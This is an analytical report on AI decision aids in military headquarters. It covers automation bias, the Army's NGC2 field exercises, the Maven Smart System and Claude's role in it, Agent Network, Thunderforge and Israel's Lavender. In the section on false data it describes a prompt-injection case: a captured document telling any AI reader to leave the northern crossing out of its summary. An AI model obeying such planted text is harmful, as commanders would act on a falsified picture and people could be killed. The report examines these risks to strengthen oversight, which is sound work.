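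How much people say they trust AI is a weak guide to whether they follow its advice. The West Point cadets and the public had almost the same overall trust scores, but the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. In the combined sample, people's beliefs about AI did not significantly predict whether they followed it. The two groups' more specific opinions matched their behaviour better. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

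Officers may use a tool even when they distrust it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argued that officers can approve AI tools they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. A commander who asks whether the staff trusts its agents will therefore learn little about whether anyone is checking them.

### Why people stop checking

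One cause of automation bias is a system's record of being right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has to reject three plans in ten stays alert, but if only three in a hundred are bad, the officer may go a whole shift without seeing one. Better models will make this problem worse because bad plans will be rarer.

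Fluent wording also hides signs about the author that a reader would normally use. An intelligence officer learns that one patrol leader counts vehicles carefully and another guesses, and can often tell which of them wrote a report. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on the subject with Air Force researchers, says that language models remove these signs. The article also describes a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's ordinary replies made people more confident but brought them "no closer to the truth". In research at Wharton, users followed an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

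Time pressure probably adds to this, but the evidence is less direct. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the harder rounds, which gave participants less time and a more obscured picture, raised the rate of changed answers after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. Because both conditions changed together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

Concern about blame can make an officer either more or less likely to follow a machine's recommendation. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly because it lets them share the guilt if something goes wrong. But Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, which would encourage a reviewer to hold fire. This may help explain why the Israeli participants were more cautious when many civilians were at risk. Rank also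 matters in a headquarters. If a general has praised the system and wants more targets by morning, a captain has to justify rejecting a recommendation but can defend approving one by citing the system. Kahn and colleagues also note that a standing order to trust a tool more than its accuracy warrants would cause harm even if no individual had automation bias.

### Sixty recommendations an hour

All of these pressures grow with the number of recommendations each person must review. Suppose a fires agent sends one officer sixty recommendations an hour, six of them wrong. Without interruptions, the officer has one minute for each. Checking one properly means opening the original drone report, seeing when the drone filmed the target, and comparing the location with friendly positions and restricted sites. Suppose this takes four minutes and catches 90% of mistakes, while a one-minute look catches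 30%. The results below also assume that the officer never rejects a good recommendation.

| Arrangement | Approved in the hour | Wrong ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| One officer spends a minute on each | 58 | 4.2 |
| One officer checks 15 properly and approves the rest unread | 59 | 4.7 |
| One officer checks 15 properly and the rest wait | 14 | 0.2 |
| Four officers check all 60 properly | 55 | 0.6 |

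In the first two arrangements, a human formally approves every strike, but most of the mistakes still get through. The third is much safer, but it leaves 45 recommendations waiting after the first hour and so loses most of the speed that the headquarters bought the agent for. The fourth keeps the speed but needs three more trained officers, although the headquarters wants a smaller staff.

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, suggested to Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that a war with a power such as China could involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. At four minutes each, checking a day's 10,000 targets would take 667 hours, or more than 80 officers working eight-hour shifts. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026,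 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Speed also changes what reviewers have to decide. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty a day. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. When that limit disappears, a reviewer who asks only whether each target is lawful could approve far more destruction than before without misjudging any of them. Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, but it is a reason to give reviewers time to ask whether a strike is worth making.

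### How well the remedies work

Wilcox and Metcalf, like Canter, want people to think about a problem before they take it to a model. The aircraft experiments give this some indirect support, because every participant committed to an answer before seeing any advice, and the cadets seldom followed wrong advice. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiments don't show how much the order mattered. The Pacific wargame suggests that delaying the use of AI isn't enough. That team also began without AI, but Wilcox and Metcalf don't mention the team having its own plan to compare with Donovan's.

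Requiring alternatives has a similar purpose. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an AI's output and verify it independently. At least one alternative should come from a person, because asking the same model for three options may not make users do either. Donovan, for example, could have offered three responses to the cyberattack that all left out Taiwan.

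The Israeli experiments suggest that explanations reduce unjustified distrust. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can also increase unjustified trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check, such as "one drone pass at dusk, six hours ago", rather than a paragraph on why the enemy would favour a particular wood.

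Of the remedies, training on model failures has the most suggestive evidence and the clearest risk. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to break models in training so that they see the limits for themselves. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they followed wrong advice less often than the public did. However, the training may not be the cause, because the academy also selects its students and the two groups took the test three years apart. In the Australian experiment, cadets who had been warned about errors made no measurable use of the labels, even the correct ones, which suggests that such training could lead officers to disregard good advice too. Horowitz and Kahn found the most reliance among people with moderate familiarity with AI, so a one-day introduction might leave officers more trusting than no course at all. Officers probably need practice with a mixture of good and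 bad outputs, with feedback on both.

The Fort Polk captains recommend naming a person to validate each product, which makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else has checked it. None of the experiments here tested this practice, though the section chiefs at Fort Polk did catch errors. A named validator who received sixty recommendations an hour and had no authority to slow the queue would mainly be someone to blame afterwards. Validators should therefore have a limit on how many items they review and the authority to hold the rest.

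Headquarters could find out with little effort which of these measures work for their own staff. During an exercise, the controllers could plant errors in the agent's output, including a few omitted facts, and count how many the reviewers catch at ten, thirty and sixty items an hour. They would also need to count the correct items that reviewers reject, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every error. A brigade that ran this test for one afternoon would at least learn how many recommendations an hour its fires officer can check. In March 2026, Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users.

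## Division-level field exercises

Most trials of AI staff tools have taken place in settings such as classrooms and offices, with steady power and a working network. Field exercises add heat, dust, long distances and an opponent who jams radios. The largest are part of the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme (NGC2), which the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado began using in exercises in September 2025 and the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii adopted later. These exercises provide better evidence about shared data than about AI agents, which barely appear in the Army's accounts of how a fire mission works.

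### Four layers and sixty companies

According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), NGC2 replaces separate systems for fires, supply and airspace with one shared body of data. An official account, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026), describes a "full stack" of four layers.

- Transport carries the data over radios, satellite links and private 5G networks.
- Infrastructure means the computers, from servers in vehicles to the cloud.
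- The data layer holds facts about units, targets and supplies in a form that every application can read. The Army counts AI models as part of this layer.
- Applications are the programs soldiers use, such as maps, planning tools and artillery software.

In July 2025 Anduril won about $100 million to build all four layers for the 4th Division. It had 11 months to do so, with a team that included Palantir, Microsoft and Govini, according to Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*. A second team under Lockheed Martin focused on the data layer for the 25th Division, which kept its existing radios and computers. More than 60 companies now contribute.

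On 22 June 2026 the U.S. Army announced a common data baseline, so both divisions will use the same data layer. Anduril leads the work. Its Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry move data between the front and the cloud, and Raft supplies software that catalogues the data and converts it between formats. Lockheed Martin still installs the full system in the 25th Division, but builds it around the data layer led by its rival Anduril.

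The Army made this choice four weeks before Project Convergence Capstone 6, the exercise it had called the culminating test of NGC2, so it had to rely on ten months of earlier feedback. In October Anduril won a further contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The first task is to extend the data layer to I Corps, a four-division headquarters for the Pacific.

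### One fire mission from observer to gun

Suppose a forward observer on the near bank of the river sees a rocket battery. *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders' readiness across the Pacific* (Bailey, 2026) describes how the 25th Division handled this kind of mission during the exercise Lightning Surge 2 in February 2026. Bailey and Walker describe the 4th Division's version, which is very similar, and the table combines the two accounts.

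| Step | What happens | Kind of work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The observer or a drone spots the battery | Sometimes AI, which can pick out likely targets in sensor data | The observer identifies the target |
| Report | A handheld device sends the target's type and position | Digital plumbing, with some AI in the 4th Division's radio network | Nobody |
| Share | The data platform sorts the report and copies it to the artillery's map and to the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS) | Mostly plumbing, though the Army calls the platform "AI-aided" | Nobody |
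| Approve | Staff check for friendly troops and aircraft and choose a weapon | Shared data | The commander or a fires officer |
| Calculate | AXS works out how to aim the guns | Ordinary ballistics | Nobody, unless an officer queries the result |
| Send | Private 5G carries the mission to the guns, with satellite radio as backup | Digital plumbing | A fires officer releases it |
| Fire | The crew fires and updates its ammunition count on a tablet | Digital plumbing | The crew |

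The clearest use of AI is at the start of the process. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, reports that the 4th Division trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets. The commander then decides whether to order a fire mission, so the models are at the "recommends" level of delegation. In Bailey's account, a fire direction officer instead works out whether, when and how to engage, and in Bailey and Walker's, a fire support officer sends the mission to the guns. These could all be parts of one procedure, but a division would need to settle whether the commander, the fire direction officer or the fire support officer must examine the original sensor data.

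The biggest time saving comes from the approval step. Before firing, the staff must confirm that no aircraft or friendly troops are in the way and that the weapon is ready. Major Walt Ange, who ran the cell that does this for the 4th Division, told The Washington Times (2025) that the work used to take up to 20 minutes and now took "seconds". This is one officer's estimate, but it is plausible. If aircraft, troops and guns all appear on one map, the staff can see where they are without telephoning three other sections, and such a map doesn't require an AI agent.

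An agent might save more time by sorting forty waiting targets or noticing that a battery is about to run out of shells. A signal officer in the 25th Division said in *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* (Bailey, 2026) that the 4th Division had used AI tools to get through its list of priority targets faster, but gave no times.

Evaluators can easily credit an agent with time that shared data saved. Suppose a mission used to take 25 minutes, 20 of them for clearance. Shared data cuts the clearance to 30 seconds and the mission to five and a half minutes. An agent then halves the other five minutes, for a total of three. The new system is about eight times faster, but the agent saved only two and a half of the 22 minutes. Evaluators could measure the agent's share by running the same missions with the AI switched off. None of the public accounts mentions such a run.

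### What the exercises measured

The 4th Division held a series of exercises called Ivy Sting, roughly every six weeks at first, and added something each time. In the first, in September 2025, the division sent a narrow set of fire missions through a test version of AXS, according to Breaking Defense's *Here's how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform*. Anduril later wrote that soldiers at Fort Carson had fired 26 live missions with AXS alongside crews using the older system, and that the AXS crews fired "in seconds". This is the closest the programme has come to a controlled comparison, but the account comes from the company selling the system and includes no table of times.

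The only published score is from Ivy Sting 3 in December, when the division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives. The division also wanted its guns to take complex missions from division headquarters while on the move, but AXS couldn't calculate some of them. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said the code wasn't due until January and called the week "massively successful". Without a list of the objectives, it's unclear whether the system nearly works or still can't do the hardest tasks.

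Later results mostly describe the size of the exercises. In Ivy Sting 4, which ended in February 2026, the division went from one networked artillery system to six (Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype*). The next exercise, Ivy Sting 5, covered 35 "mission threads", or chains of linked tasks. In May, Ivy Mass put two brigades in the field against a live opponent. Its goals included a shorter average time from sensor to decision, less mental load on soldiers and more reliable systems, but the official account gives no figures for any of them. In its accounts of Lightning Surge, the 25th Division says the fires process got faster but gives no times.

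Project Convergence Capstone 6 ran from 20 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert. About 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Division fought mock battles against the opposing force based there and tried more than 90 technologies. This was a tougher test than the earlier ones because the organisers kept vendors out of the training area. During development, engineers had worked beside the soldiers and fixed code almost as soon as problems appeared.

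The Army declared NGC2 ready to expand on the day the exercise ended. Its Test and Evaluation Command was collecting soldiers' comments and matching them with the systems' digital logs, so that it could trace a complaint about a slow application to its cause. When DefenseScoop asked in August what the exercise had revealed about NGC2, the command was still working on the results and had nothing to share (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026). The Army's summary says that NGC2 shortened the sequence from finding a target to striking it, but does not say by how much.

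Ellis told Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) that "what really worked was the common visualization", a shared view of friendly troops and the suspected enemy that let the division fire and manoeuvre faster. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* reports that troops also liked the live location tracking and some of the AI-backed applications. But equipment overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed.

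The fire mission also had a gap at its start, where a scout whose drone found the rocket battery might still have had to report it by radio. Anduril said its Bolt-M drone was on the network, but the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed either said the drones they were testing weren't connected or didn't know.

Ellis is the most quoted source on NGC2. He is fairly candid, since he also called it "functional but not optimized", but he is not neutral, because he ran the Army office that oversaw the earlier prototype before taking over the division. Congress was more sceptical. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that Congress was considering withholding half the programme's money until it had proof that the system worked.

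### A headquarters in a vehicle

At Ivy Mass, Ellis's command post was a Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle. It served as the main "hub", with enough onboard computing power to run applications when the cloud connection failed. Tanks, trucks and other Strykers acted as "spokes" that used the hub's applications while moving. A brigade commander could therefore watch the crossing from a vehicle near the riverbank instead of from a tent full of screens several miles back.

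The rest of the staff can be much further away. In Ivy Sting 3 the artillery staff worked from several separate sites. In May 2026 the 25th Division ran Lightning Surge 3 from Hawaii, the mainland United States and the Philippines at once, with sensors, fires and airspace control feeding one data platform. An intelligence officer in Hawaii could in principle write the enemy estimate for a unit thousands of miles away, as long as the link between them stays up.

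Spreading out helps only if the enemy can't tell which vehicle holds the general. Persistent Systems, which makes the radios and has sold the Army $121.5 million worth of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that a command truck now "looks exactly like the gun" to the eye and to a radio detector. A hub that handled far more traffic than its neighbours might still stand out. Nobody has published how often the practice enemy found Ellis's vehicle.

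Very little of this depends on AI. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Texas-based corps began replacing its old network in September 2026 with only the transport and infrastructure layers. The corps gets smaller satellite antennas, servers and software that manages network traffic, so it can set up and leave a site faster. The data and applications come later. AI would matter more if the Army wanted to cut command post staff as well as spread them out, because a Stryker seats only a few of them and a person or software still has to keep the estimates current.

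Shared data has already changed one part of the executive officer's day. Ellis told Defense One that he could get what he needed from the software rather than "have the hour-long staff meeting". But in that meeting, a supply officer might hear the fires planner counting on ammunition that hadn't arrived. A commander reading a screen alone in a vehicle may not catch that. An executive-officer agent could look for such conflicts, though the only language-model agent named in the accounts of these exercises as doing staff work is the U.S. Army's experimental COA-GPT.

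### When the link fails

In Ivy Sting 4, a simulated jammer cut a cavalry squadron off from the division's cloud. The squadron kept track of the battle on its own equipment, found the jammer without a satellite feed and attacked it with mortars. When the link returned, the squadron's data and the division's merged "seamlessly", according to the squadron's commander. An Anduril executive told The Washington Times that in another test, a company of rocket launchers lost contact with its headquarters and still completed a fire mission by sharing data among its own vehicles.

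Both cases are encouraging, but neither shows what would happen to an AI agent, because a language model needs far more computing power than keeping a map up to date. Just storing a model with 70 billion parameters at four bits each takes 35 gigabytes of memory, which a server in a vehicle could manage. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes. A staff that plans with the large model may therefore have only the small one, or none, when jamming starts. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI for the programme, told Heininger that computing is almost unlimited at the strategic level but that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". Officials want soldiers to be able to adjust models in the field, but they haven't said how well a cut-down model plans.

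Reconnecting can also cause errors. For example, a cut-off squadron might record at 02:10 that a bridge has collapsed, and at 02:20 someone at division, working from an older photograph, might record that it is standing. If the software keeps only the latest entry when the link returns, it will list the bridge as standing, and an agent will route tanks over it. Each record needs the time of the observation as well as the time it was entered.

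The jamming at Fort Irwin disrupted drone video until operators flew higher. A separate simulation team loaded the network with messages from imaginary units, so NGC2 had to handle roughly as much traffic as it would in a full war. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that the team was still working on fuller models of broken and intermittent networks and hoped to have a better model of non-kinetic effects by the next experiment. The exercise therefore tested NGC2 more thoroughly against heavy traffic than against the worst disruption an enemy could cause to its connections.

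Heat was a problem, and soldiers cooled some antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Running AI models in the same vehicles would add to the heat. Some soldiers also lost access to parts of the platform for a time, and others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. A brigade should probably keep the whiteboard maps even after all its soldiers can use the tablets.

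### The security memo and false data

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, rated it "very high risk" in an internal memo. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters story, gives the reasons. Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. The Army hadn't assessed some of the outside companies' applications. One had 25 severe flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws waiting for review. Chiulli thought an enemy could probably get in and stay undetected.

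Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, replied that the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing weaknesses. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint about who could see what across the whole system.

Security reviews are meant to find such flaws in early prototypes, and the Army seems to have acted on them. By July 2026 it was scanning each application's code before admitting it and continuing to scan it afterwards, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). In recent testing, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while people investigated. These are the right measures, but the descriptions come from officials, and the Army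 hasn't published a new risk rating to compare with the old one.

Agents would make the weaknesses the memo describes more dangerous. A sergeant with too much access might read a few secret files in an afternoon, while an agent with the same access could read all of them in minutes and copy what it found into an order for forty units. Without a log, nobody could work out which file had led the agent to recommend a strike.

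An enemy who can't break into the system can still feed it false information. The simplest way is to put a decoy launcher where a drone will see it. Someone with a captured tablet could also report a friendly unit in the wrong place. Language models are vulnerable in another way, because they can mistake text they read for an instruction. A captured document might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to leave the northern crossing out of its summary.

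A successful deception spreads quickly through shared data, since the same false record reaches the intelligence officer, the fires planner and the supply section at once. Sergeant Major Kenneth Alexander of the 25th Division's artillery told Bailey that sending data from machine to machine was "taking out the element of human error". Automatic transfer does prevent typing mistakes, but it also removes a chance to catch false data, because a soldier who has to type in a target's position may notice that it is in the middle of a village.

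In Ivy Mass, a red team playing the enemy attacked units with cyber and electronic weapons. The public accounts of the exercises don't describe a test of planted reports or decoys. Such a test would be fairly easy to add. The red team could set out ten dummy launchers, and the evaluators could count how many became fire missions and record who, if anyone, had raised a doubt.

### Units that can't use their data

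During Ivy Sting 3, Ellis pointed a reporter to an entire unit's supply status, which was written on a piece of ration-pack cardboard tucked behind a radio. AI agents cannot read records kept this way. The division has since fitted a tank, an infantry fighting vehicle and several Strykers, out of many hundreds of vehicles, with sensors that automatically report fuel and ammunition.

The problem is organization as well as equipment. *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026) reported in November 2026 that many units aren't built to use data, even as Army and industry speakers suggested that AI might move intelligence up and down the chain of command more quickly. In a traditional staff, no one is clearly responsible for deciding which of two conflicting positions is right, giving a new application access to the data it needs, or noticing that a battalion stopped reporting three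 hours ago.

The 4th Division had to create a Command and Control Support Element under its chief of staff to run the data and application layers and deal with the vendors, while its signal staff remained responsible for the radios. The system was meant to shrink headquarters, but its first effect was to add a staff organisation. The Army has also opened a central data operations centre, which its director described as the "9-1-1" for units with data problems (U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge*). The centre should help units as long as they can still reach it.

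The 4th Division is a poor guide to how other units will fare, because it had a commander who knew the prototype, a laboratory full of engineers at its home base and almost a year of practice. Officials expect later units to adopt the system in less time. I Corps hopes to have it throughout the formation by the end of fiscal 2027, though its commander told reporters that this depends on money he doesn't control (Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). In an earlier exercise with data teams, described in War on the Rocks, many of the staff had never trained on the tools. One officer liked what he saw but said he had no time to learn a new tool during an operation.

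## Systems in service and in war

While the 4th Infantry Division was still testing its software, other headquarters were using AI to help choose targets in a war. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, which the US military had in every theatre command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Headquarters at war publish even less than exercise staffs do. Demonstrations and researchers with access to users have shown fairly well what Maven does, but much less is public about how officers used it against Iran in 2026, and most of that comes from unnamed officials.

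### From drone video to a strike order

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when it had far more drone cameras than analysts to watch the video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main supplier. The fullest public account, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. It distinguishes Project Maven, which includes models that recognise objects in images, from the Maven Smart System, the platform where people see and use the results.

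Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to its version of the platform in 2024. The platform puts data from drones, radars, intercepted signals and documents on one map. A computer-vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user then selects the target and compares the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks an option, sends the order and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

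Maven therefore covers part of the intelligence officer's job and part of the fires planner's. Much of the gain probably comes from joining the two. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If those figures are taken literally, software that did all the collecting would let an analyst do 33 times as much analysis, even without AI.

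Maven operates at the recommending level of delegation. It proposes targets and weapons, a person chooses, and the software passes the order on. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurement of either.

The evidence of adoption is much stronger. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number has doubled every six months. At that rate, it would have about 80,000 a year later. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

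### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that twenty people using it can do the work of two thousand. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco writes that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps showed in its Scarlet Dragon exercises that its targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the one used in the 2003 Iraq war. The 2003 cell, widely seen as the most efficient in US history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

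Probasco gives no reference or data for this comparison. The researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors without attributing quotations, and watched one development exercise, so the figure may well have come from someone involved in the programme. They studied how the Pentagon managed to build the software, and deliberately left out details of how it performs.

Later writers have made the claim look better supported than it is. CSIS quotes it as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites only the 2024 study and uses the ratio as a benchmark for what AI might do for ammunition supply and air planning. The wording has also become stronger. The 2024 study said the corps had "demonstrated an ability to match" the older cell, while the 2026 paper says its twenty people "accomplished" work that "required"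 2,000. The 2026 paper dates this to 2022, and CSIS dates it to exercises in 2023–24.

The two headcounts probably don't cover the same kinds of people. The twenty sat in the targeting cell, while the two thousand in 2003 seem to include staff who supported the cell from elsewhere. The corps also had support from at least 21 companies that worked on the software, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. If 200 people elsewhere supported the twenty, and half of the two thousand mainly did other work, the ratio would fall from 100 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, which would still be a large improvement.

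Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, time from detection to strike, or the share of targets the staff identified correctly. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, while the corps was firing at practice targets and had networks that had improved over two decades. The claim is reasonable evidence that a small cell can keep up a fast pace in an exercise, but the ratio is too uncertain for deciding how many officers a headquarters needs.

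Soldiers in the study noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy dropped. These users were clearly checking the algorithms, though they had engineers nearby and were not under fire.

Army leaders hoped that Maven would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If all twenty people spent the whole hour on these decisions, each would have 72 seconds per target. That is close to the one minute per recommendation in the earlier example, in which most mistakes got through.

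### Claude inside Maven

Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024 it announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude became the model behind Maven's language features. According to the documents CSIS reviewed, Maven Threads works with files that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio gives users assistants that have their own information and tools. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret the enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

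These are largely the duties of the intelligence agent described earlier, at the levels of drafting and recommending. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together that would be a fifty-fold gain, but the official's figure comes with no account of which steps were timed, a detail worth asking about given the Air Force's claim of "400 times faster."

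It is also unclear how staffs use the agents in operations. A 2023 Palantir video shows an assistant proposing courses of action, but it illustrated planned features. Agent Studio exists, but that doesn't show that any headquarters has let an agent rank its targets. The press has reported that US forces used Claude through Maven against Iran, and through an unspecified Palantir system in the capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in early 2026.

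The Pentagon has since set out to replace Claude because of a contract dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using other models. A new model may be better, but it will fail on different tasks, so officers who had learned when to distrust Claude will need to learn when to distrust its replacement.

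### NATO's version

NATO's operational command committed to Maven in April 2025 and planned to start using it within 30 days (Breaking Defense, *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*, 2025). On 22 June 2026 the system reached what NATO (2026) calls "full technical operational capability", meaning that it met the command's requirements. It also received security approval for the classified network, and can run models from France's Mistral and America's Meta. Staff built more than 50 applications on it during 2025 (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, 2026).

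Meeting the requirements doesn't show that NATO's headquarters now make better decisions. In the alliance's own example, Maven helped run the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026 by automating the script and the opposing force's responses. About 550 people used the system at the centre that hosts such exercises, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). In March, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of a headquarters about to receive Maven, told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

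A country may give NATO a commercial satellite image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the programme's AI chief, explained in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that staff can tag the image with this condition, and the software then keeps it out of the targeting workflow. Language-model agents handle such conditions badly, and one might lose the words "not for targeting" when it summarises a file. Here ordinary code enforces the condition, though someone still has to attach the tag.

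As described, NATO's system drafts and recommends. Lubecke wants to go further, with machines passing data directly to one another and humans getting involved only "when they have to". The system could then assign tasks, depending on which messages the machines are allowed to send.

### Agent Network and Thunderforge

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a tool that it said gives commanders options "within seconds". The tool combines Palantir's command-and-control software with orchestration software from Lumbra, a company led by former military and intelligence personnel. Central Command, which had been using Maven against Iran since February, is not one of the partners. The Pentagon did not say in its announcement whether the Pacific, Southern or European command had used the tool in an operation.

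The Department of War says "commanders" approve the options, but it doesn't say which officer does so, what evidence that officer sees, or how long the officer has to examine it. The stated time, in seconds, covers only producing the options. Officially, Agent Network only recommends, but its constant scanning also helps determine which developments a commander hears about. If it could redirect a drone to confirm a target, it would also be assigning tasks, but the announcement mentions no such power.

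Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) gives two reasons for doubt. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it must fail at tasks that need more. This limit matters for a model that answers in one go, but an agent can take more steps or pass the calculation to ordinary software. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme also said that many offices were building agents and that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge.

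In November the Pentagon gave the office that leads the project a new name, the "Super Intelligence Office". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's existing programmes continue.

Thunderforge helps theatre commands write and test large plans, which is slower work than targeting. The Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead the prototype in March 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). The design combines Scale AI's agents with Anduril's Lattice and language models from Microsoft, and the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were due to receive it first, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Thunderforge drafts plans and makes recommendations, and its "automated workflows" might also assign some tasks.

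The most recent public claims about it come from Scale AI's marketing. *Media Monitor* (2026), an October summary of a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book, describes the technology as deployed at both commands. It adds that "independent testing by a leading defense research organization" found that teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work as good as or better than that of control groups. Control groups are a strength that most of the staff college trials lacked, but the summary doesn't name the tester or say how many teams took part.

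Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for the same e-book, applies the 36% to "strategic and operational planning time" as a whole. That would be a much larger saving than a 36% cut in mission analysis alone. If mission analysis takes 30% of a planning cycle, cutting it by 36% shortens the cycle by only about 11%.

### Israeli and Ukrainian systems

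Israel's army used AI to produce targets in Gaza well before the Iran war. One system, the Gospel, proposes buildings to strike, and another, Lavender, marks people as suspected militants. The most detailed account is Yuval Abraham's report in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the Gaza war, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

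The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite both Abraham's report and a statement by the army. Both accounts could be partly true, since a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how long analysts spent on each target.

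If the officers' figures are accurate, a nominal review can take very little time. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work, while four minutes each would take almost 2,500. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and checking the target's sex would catch few of those errors.

Ukraine's Delta is closer to the shared map in the American division exercises. It combines reports and other intelligence so that units can see the enemy and choose targets. In a 2024 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar asked whether Ukraine already had the kind of linked command system the Pentagon has spent years trying to build. There is no figure for Delta comparable to Lavender's 20 seconds, and sharing a map doesn't in itself delegate a decision. Ukrainian experience also gives reason for caution about automatic recognition. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer,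 told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets, not more", because the enemy camouflages them.

| System | Level of delegation | Main basis for placing it there |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | Recommends | Public demonstrations |
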